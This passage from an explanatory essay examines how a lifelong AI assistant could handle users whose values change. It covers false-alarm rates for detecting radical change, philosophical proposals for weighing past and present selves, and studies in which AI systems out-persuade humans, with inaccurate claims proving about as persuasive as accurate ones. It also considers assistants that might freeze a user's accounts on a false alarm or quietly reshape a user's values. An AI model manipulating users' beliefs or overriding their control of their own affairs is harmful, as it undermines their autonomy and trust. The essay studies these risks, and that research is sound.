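| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 people flagged, or about 15%, have changed radically. The figures are invented, since nobody has built such a test or measured its accuracy, but a 90% detection rate and a 5% false-positive rate are probably generous.

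The share of alarms that are correct depends mainly on how common radical change is. If one user in 1,000 has changed radically, only 2% of alarms are correct. The figure rises to 82% if 20% of users have changed, which is roughly the share of 55-year-olds who develop dementia by age 85. The same test could therefore be nearly useless for a healthy 40-year-old and quite informative for an 85-year-old.

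Repeating the test every year makes false alarms more likely if one positive result is enough to raise an alarm. Over 40 years, 87% of the users who had never changed would trigger at least one, assuming that each year's errors are independent. Requiring two positive tests in a row makes false alarms much rarer. On the same assumption, the two tests together would flag 81 of the 100 people who had changed and miss the other 19. They would also flag about 25 who had not changed, so 77% of alarms would be correct. In practice, errors would tend to recur, because a user with a dark sense of humour may test positive every year.

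What the assistant does after an alarm matters as much as the test's accuracy. If it only asks, "You used to want this money to go to your sister. Has that changed?", 495 people have to answer an unnecessary question, but if it freezes their accounts, they lose control of their money because of a statistical error.

### Acting where earlier and later selves agree

Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible aims for an assistant whose user can change. They found that each either rewards influence the user may not want or leaves the assistant doing very little. The most cautious aim allows an action only if every possible version of the user would rate it at least as highly as inaction. Alice at both stages probably wants her dentist's appointments in her diary and her bills paid on time, so the assistant can do those things. The two disagree about fast food, so there it would do nothing.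 It would also have to do nothing in Bob's case, because one version of him always wants conspiracy theories and the other never does.

That caution also has drawbacks. Doing nothing about the fast food in effect favors the earlier Alice. A therapist or teacher who acted only when every possible future version of a client or student agreed would rarely help anyone change.

Another approach, proposed by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, is for people to decide by combining the values of their past, present and expected future selves, giving each a weight. Suppose that refusing to order the food gains 6 points by the earlier Alice's values and loses 4 by the present Alice's. The assistant should then refuse if the earlier Alice's values get more than 40% of the total weight, and order the food if they get less. Tan and colleagues describe setting the weights as an unsolved problem. They add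 that treating a life as a series of separate selves ignores the practical unity that makes someone one person.

They suggest asking what a good assistant would do, instead of treating anyone's preferences as the final target. They say a good assistant admits it is unsure what the person wants and does not assume that a preference from one setting applies in another. It leaves hard choices to the person and lets their values grow without steering or restricting them. We expect much the same of a good trustee. This standard is vaguer than a formula, and people will disagree about what it requires in hard cases, but it does not commit the assistant in advance to siding with either the earlier Alice or the later one.

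### When the assistant causes the change

All four rules become harder to apply if the assistant itself has changed the user. Current AI systems can change opinions in the short term. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader for about 15 minutes, and then rated their agreement again.

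The AI systems moved opinions further than every group of humans did. The difference was 8.2 points for ordinary members of the public, 5.9 for professional canvassers and 4.6 for elite debaters, who included four world champions. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

The AI systems' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they supply. They made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. An AI system limited to human speed and message length made about 12 and did no better than coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants mostly failed to tell them apart.

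Among the 2,782 participants questioned again after five to ten months, the AI systems' persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. In a separate experiment on charitable giving, AI systems initially raised more money than canvassers, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. This fits the wider evidence that opinions tend to return to a set point after a disturbance.

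A lifelong assistant could have much more influence than the conversations in these experiments. Participants talked to a stranger, typically for 10 to 15 minutes, whereas a user might talk to an assistant every day and trust it with private matters. If each conversation left a lasting shift of 1.9 points and the shifts added up, ten conversations on one topic would move someone by 19 points. But nobody has tested whether the shifts add up, and later conversations may well have less effect than the first. The experiments also measured opinions on specific policies, which change more easily than basic values.

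An assistant can influence someone without arguing. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who wrote with the help of an opinionated AI model shifted towards its views. An assistant's influence is not always harmful. They also cite a study in which short conversations with an AI system reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, for at least two months. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) raises the question of whether an assistant should sometimes challenge what a user wants now for their long-term benefit. Never doing so may leave people stuck, but an assistant that does it often takes on a large part in deciding who they become.

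Harmful influence is hard to tell from ordinary development, even with a full transcript. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI systems, counts a change in values as a distortion only if there is explicit evidence that the AI system caused it. Signs include a user who later feels "talked into" a moral position, or who resents having left a moral judgement to the system. These criteria avoid blaming the AI system for every change of mind, but they miss anyone who, like Bob, never regrets the change.

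No study has followed an AI assistant and one user for decades, because conversational assistants came into wide use only in late 2022. Claims about how such an assistant would affect someone's values over 40 years are extrapolations from short experiments, simulations and studies of people who didn't have one.

Those older studies do provide a baseline for measuring a system's influence, which Carroll and colleagues define as the difference between how a person's preferences develop with the system and how they would have developed without it. The Dutch panel ended in 2020, so its members' values changed without AI assistants of this kind. If a similar panel of assistant users had a corrected 12-year correlation of .90 instead of .83, the share who moved by more than one SD on a typical value would be 2.5% instead of 9%. That could mean assistants were holding people to their old priorities.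 A correlation well below .83 could mean assistants were changing people more than ordinary life does. Researchers would still have to rule out other differences between the two panels' periods and members.

Such a comparison works only for groups. If a woman who has talked to her assistant every day since she was 30 leaves her church at 55, nobody can observe what she would have done without the assistant. About one American in ten changes religion after 30 anyway, so she might have left even if she had never used one.
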